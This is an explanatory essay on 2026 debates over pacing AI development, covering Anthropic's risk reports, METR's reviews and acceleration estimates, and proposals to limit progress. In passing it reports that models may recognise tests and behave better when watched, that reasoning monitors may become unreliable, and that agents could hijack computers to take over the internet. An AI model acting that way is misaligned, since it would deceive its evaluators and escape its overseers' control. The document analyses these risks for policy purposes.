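In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning that a system acts against its developers' intentions, as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, points out that the previous rating was "very low". The post also says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological dangers, which its staff had not noticed earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations, including that models might have hidden abilities, that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and that they might recognise tests more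 often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

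If people are safe mainly because the models' abilities are limited, that safety will not last as the models improve. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Some examples omitted from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

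The use of an AI system can supply evidence that the company's own argument for its safety lacks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field since its release. The model turned out to be safe enough, but if it had been dangerous, the evidence from its use would have come too late.

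### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

METR got closer to the evidence later in the year. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models that the company had not released. They wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of AI. The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

| Estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress | Compared with the earlier rate |
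|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. These figures, which Bot Mutiny summarises, cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far they apply to other work.

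METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. As a result, readers can't check the report's central conclusion. This is a dilemma for anyone who wants AI to slow down, because publishing the evidence might speed up the race, but withholding it leaves voters and legislators to rely on METR's word.

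METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies to let it in and acknowledges that it could lose access by criticising redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. The company has conflicting interests, since rapid progress appeals to investors but may alarm regulators. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in August Anthropic told the public its speed-up was "not yet" twofold, but wrote in the private version of its report that it was plausible the total already exceeded two.

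Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, drew a dramatic conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If computing power hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
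2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the increase needed by now is perhaps 10 times.
4. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

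The second step magnifies any error in the first. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, at the lower end of METR's range, the same reasoning gives an increase in labour of only about 1.7 to 2.6 times. The fourth step assumes that there are no bottlenecks. METR found no obvious one, but Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

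Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both the agents' behaviour and the pace surprised people who study these systems professionally. The surprise about pace may have delayed a warning. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

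### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from 5 for the model before it. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the test had too few long tasks left for the model to fail.

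When models can complete nearly all the tasks in a test, the results also depend more on how analysts process them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those for older models less.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. The models were weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests for AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments.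 Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly found that measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress elsewhere could be slower or just harder to measure.

This is a practical problem for pacing. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can observe how far a developer has gone. But if a regulator had capped Anthropic's progress at 1.5 times the old rate, the estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 would not have shown whether the company had complied. A regulator might limit the growth of computing power instead, since computing power is easier to measure than ability. But that limit could have missed this speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

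## Proposals to slow AI, and what each assumes can be known

Limiting the speed of AI development requires deciding what to measure and how much of it to allow. The right amount is hard to set when nobody can say what the next systems will be able to do. Some people who want to slow AI assume much more foresight than others.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories warned that competition was pushing companies to neglect safety (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026), but the companies carried on training.

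A pause of fixed length, such as six months, makes sense only if people can tell when to start it and if studying existing systems during it would make later ones safer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks people would have learned little from such a pause in 2023. Others think the proposal should have asked for a longer one.

### Halting below a conservative limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In November 2025 its researchers drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it too soon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules:

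- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep a large cluster of AI chips outside a monitored facility. The limit is equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect.

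People could keep using existing AI systems. The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical alignment problems, which might take decades.

Scher and colleagues defend the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Like Jonas's rule, this argument favors caution without specifying how much. If ignorance were the only consideration, a limit of 10²³ operations would be safer than one of 10²⁴, and allowing no training at all would be safer still.

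The choice of 10²⁴ makes more sense as a judgement based on experience. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, was already widely used and had not caused a catastrophe. People therefore had some evidence that models trained at this scale were tolerable, but much less about larger ones.

Even a well-chosen limit would become less safe as algorithms improved. If training became three times as efficient each year (an invented rate), a model trained at the limit in three years would match one trained today with 27 times as much computing power. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed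 the models took many more. Computing power is therefore a less reliable guide to ability than it seemed when Scher and colleagues chose their limit.

They admit that a halt would give up useful abilities and America's lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept this because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. But by Bostrom's reasoning, if the danger is 10% and only people now alive count, eliminating it justifies a delay of at most about 13 years, because a tenth of those people would die in that time. Justifying a halt of several decades requires a higher estimate of the danger or some concern for future generations.

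### Pausing early and resuming slowly

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also wants a long delay but allows for the possibility that China won't agree to one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

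This plan depends on a forecast about safety research. Lifland thinks that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and that making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

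People have often misjudged the pace of AI research, so Lifland could be wrong about how long it will take to make AI safe. He would end the delay once researchers were highly confident of safety, which could happen early if alignment turned out to be easy. But if some of the necessary knowledge can come only from building more capable systems, waiting might never produce that confidence.

### Why Amodei wants to slow AI now but not in 2023

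On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), they wanted to make sure that people could slow down later, but were not asking anyone to do so yet.

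That request requires very little foresight. Someone who has no idea whether AI will need slowing can still see value in having the option. The main drawback is that governments could misuse tools for monitoring and stopping AI development, as Bostrom has warned.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing AI now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared more capable agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

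He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He writes that working on their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

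This argument is about when people can start to learn by waiting, and the events of July support it. Researchers could hardly have studied how 1,200 agents cooperate before such agents existed. But people could have used a pause in 2023 to train inspectors and draft laws, for example. Amodei himself says that slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate, which was also true in 2023.

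Lifland and Amodei disagree more about how long to wait than about whether waiting would help. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and two years of work would halve it. The risk would fall by an average of 5 percentage points a year, about eight times what Bostrom's rule requires for people now alive. Both men could support waiting those two years, but Lifland expects that many more would be necessary.

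Amodei's plan has three steps, which people need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much as if they were employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

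Companies would continue to train better models but would spend more time making them safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

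He also rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they train and test their systems. This answers versions of the ruin argument that use a constant risk at every step. But his objection assumes that developers can tell which choices reduce the danger, and METR's October review of Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that they can.

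### Waiting before AI improves AI

In the November essay, Amodei proposes a law to limit how quickly AI can improve itself. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop future models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI* that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

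Lifland estimates that these measures would have modest effects:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The top row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts. Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its researchers can keep working in the meantime.

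A two-week wait could still be useful apart from the delay itself, because it gives evaluators a chance to find any hidden flaw in a new model before the model helps to build its successor. Two weeks may be too short, as OpenAI's slow response to its agents' messages suggests.

### What pretraining loss measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed a shared measure of progress that companies could use to pace AI development. The measure comes from *pretraining*, the first of the two main stages of training, in which a model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training rewards its successes.

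*Pretraining loss* measures how well the model predicts text that researchers kept out of its training. If the text has *N* tokens, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, then:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. If it always gave 37%, the loss would be about 0.99, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss.

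According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, at a rate of about 0.156 a year.

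Pachocki suggests that developers agree on a level of loss, together with other measurements, and promise not to go beyond it until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible condition for going further is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. Once the conditions were met, developers would set the next limit.

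### How a limit on loss can fail

Developers could get around such a limit by making the loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it can still do nearly everything that doesn't require that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

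Honest companies could also get different losses from equally good models, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the sum in the formula is 1,300 for both. A company that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens gets a loss of 1.0, while one that divides it into 1,950 gets about 0.67. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*, a LessWrong post by Davidmanheim (2026), warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. People at OpenAI replied that adjusting for the difference is easy, and they are right about this example, since both companies could divide by the number of words instead of tokens.

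The more serious problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is a good research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Faisal reports the figures he used, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

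| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress over that period.

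Limiting only pretraining could also make AI less safe. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news account, Kaplan expects companies to respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train models. Suppose a limit freezes AI abilities for a year, and companies then take three months to return to their old trend. People gain a year to prepare, but then face 15 months of progress in three months, five times the usual rate.

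Larsen and colleagues recognise these problems and still favour a limit on loss. They think the extra time could be worth more than what is lost when progress later accelerates, and that companies could gradually tighten the rule and add limits on research. The extra time would help least with dangers that people can study only in the systems that arrive during that acceleration.

### Choosing a limit takes a forecast

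Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to about 0.68–0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

A vague forecast can be enough for some decisions. If people expect something important to change near 0.70, they have a reason to examine models more carefully before going lower. But they can't tell which safeguards will be sufficient without some idea of what the models will be able to do.

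They may also need to know how soon a model will reach the limit. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, but at the earlier rate this would take nearly three years. A developer that needed a year to build a new monitoring system would have enough time only at the earlier rate.

Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's abilities after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the danger than loss is. But people can test a model's final abilities only after training it, whereas loss gives earlier information about how strong it will be.

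In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing means. He distinguishes safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, limits on how much progress they may make at a time, and limits on inputs such as computing power. Setting a safety standard requires knowing what a safe system looks like, and a limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

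Limits on the rate of progress suit deep uncertainty best. Leicht explains that people can support them without fearing any particular disaster, because their worry is that AI is changing faster than people can respond. A government could therefore base the limit partly on how long its own agencies take to repair software or change a rule, which it knows much better than what AI will do next. This still assumes that people will notice problems in time and survive the first ones.

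Congress has not yet passed any such limit. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Some bills rely on regular reports, but Leicht doubts these would be frequent enough, because a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

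### Who benefits and who decides

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, rejects the premise that people can foresee these dangers. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) prefers "doubt in our ability to foresee the future" and faith that humanity will work things out along the way. If the worst happens, he is content to follow New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die". This is one of the purest recent statements of the anti-steering view, but like Cowen's case it relies on a hopeful forecast. The motto is also a poor rule for society, because the worst outcome would also kill people who disagree with Thompson.

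Thompson's commercial argument is better. He accepts that the leading companies are sincerely concerned about safety, but points out that a slowdown would also solve business problems for them, because rapid improvement has created gaps they need time to close. This is a reason not to let those companies choose the limit themselves, though it doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, objects mainly that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he published them. Karpf also has little faith in embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and governments can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic was inviting its evaluators in. If evaluators earn much less than the staff around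 them, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this by asking Congress to require embedded evaluators and independent testing at every leading company. Such a law would make it harder for a company to dismiss its critics, but it would not by itself produce enough skilled evaluators who don't want to work for the companies they inspect.

### Betting on disaster

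Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that somebody could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that they already have, and that they have mostly advised buying. For example, they told him to invest in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well. Worriers think AI will transform the economy and might also kill everyone. As Yglesias says, the first belief matters more to an investor, so worriers and optimists give similar advice.

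He finds it slightly embarrassing that the two groups' predictions are so hard to tell apart. But investments are a poor way to distinguish them, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Someone who expects to die soon has a reason to save less, although people save and borrow for many other reasons.

Predictions about smaller events would be a better test. Amodei's warning in September 2026 that agents could soon take over the internet is close to such a prediction. If evaluators find in September 2027 that the best agents are nowhere near able to do this, that should lower people's confidence in his sense of how fast AI is advancing.

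### Getting a rival to stop

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because it would let China catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that China was also hostile to the idea. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Advocates who present slowing as a way to stay ahead of China give China little reason to join. The two governments can still cooperate on narrower matters. Amodei noted in November that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

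Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask when two rival states would pause out of self-interest. Each can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, or pause to make its work as safe as possible. Four situations can arise:

- Both states prefer to pause, whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause as well.
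- The leader pauses, but the state that is behind races to overtake it.

The situation two states face depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, the gap between them, the advantage of winning the race, and how uncertain they are about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty widens the range of cases in which both should pause. States that are confident about the technology have more reason to race.

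A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose two equally strong states value a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. Let *C* be how bad catastrophe would be, on the same scale. If one state races while the other pauses:

- When the racer is certain to finish first, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This beats pausing if *C* is below about 2.3.
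- When the racer has only a 70% chance of finishing first, racing is worth 0.595 − 0.105*C*. This beats pausing only if *C* is below about 0.9.

A state that considers catastrophe as bad as victory is good (*C* = 1) would race if it was certain to win but honour a mutual pause if it was unsure. Unpredictability can therefore favour slowing even among purely self-interested governments.

Whether uncertainty favors a pause depends on what governments are uncertain about. Roussel and colleagues fix the chance of catastrophe at 15%, but a government that distrusted that figure could assume 1% and race to build superintelligence. Rapid progress in 2026 has probably made governments more confident that superintelligence is possible, which in Roussel and colleagues' model leaves less room for a pause. They think that room is limited now but could grow, because people are taking the danger of losing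 control more seriously. Each state would also need a way to check that the other had paused.

### Which proposals amount to maximal slowing

Supporters of maximal slowing would extend any delay for as long as they could enforce it. The proposals differ in what would persuade their supporters to end a delay.

| Proposal | What its supporters need to know | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|
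| 2023 letter | That six months of work on existing systems would help | A date |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | How much training is safe, and that superintelligence is too dangerous for now | Solutions to the critical problems of alignment |
| Lifland's pause | That making superintelligence safe will take many years | High confidence in safety |
| Staff letter | Very little | It doesn't restrict anything yet |
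| Pachocki's limits | Roughly where new abilities will appear, and what monitoring they require | Better monitoring, until the next limit |
| Amodei's pacing | That a year or two of research would greatly reduce the danger | Enough time for safeguards, which outsiders confirm |

The treaty and Lifland's pause come closest to maximal slowing, but only for the most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues' treaty would halt new capabilities worldwide, possibly for decades, while letting people use existing systems. They say bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies but make an exception for superintelligence, so they are not applying a general rule about unpredictable technology. Lifland's fallback is to go as slowly as competition with China permits, which is nearly the definition of maximal slowing, though he too would stop slowing AI once researchers knew how to build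 the systems safely.

Amodei's plan is pacing, and so is Pachocki's as he describes it, but Pachocki's could become a halt. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to the LessWrong post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, and the companies required such evidence before passing the first limit, they could be stuck there indefinitely.
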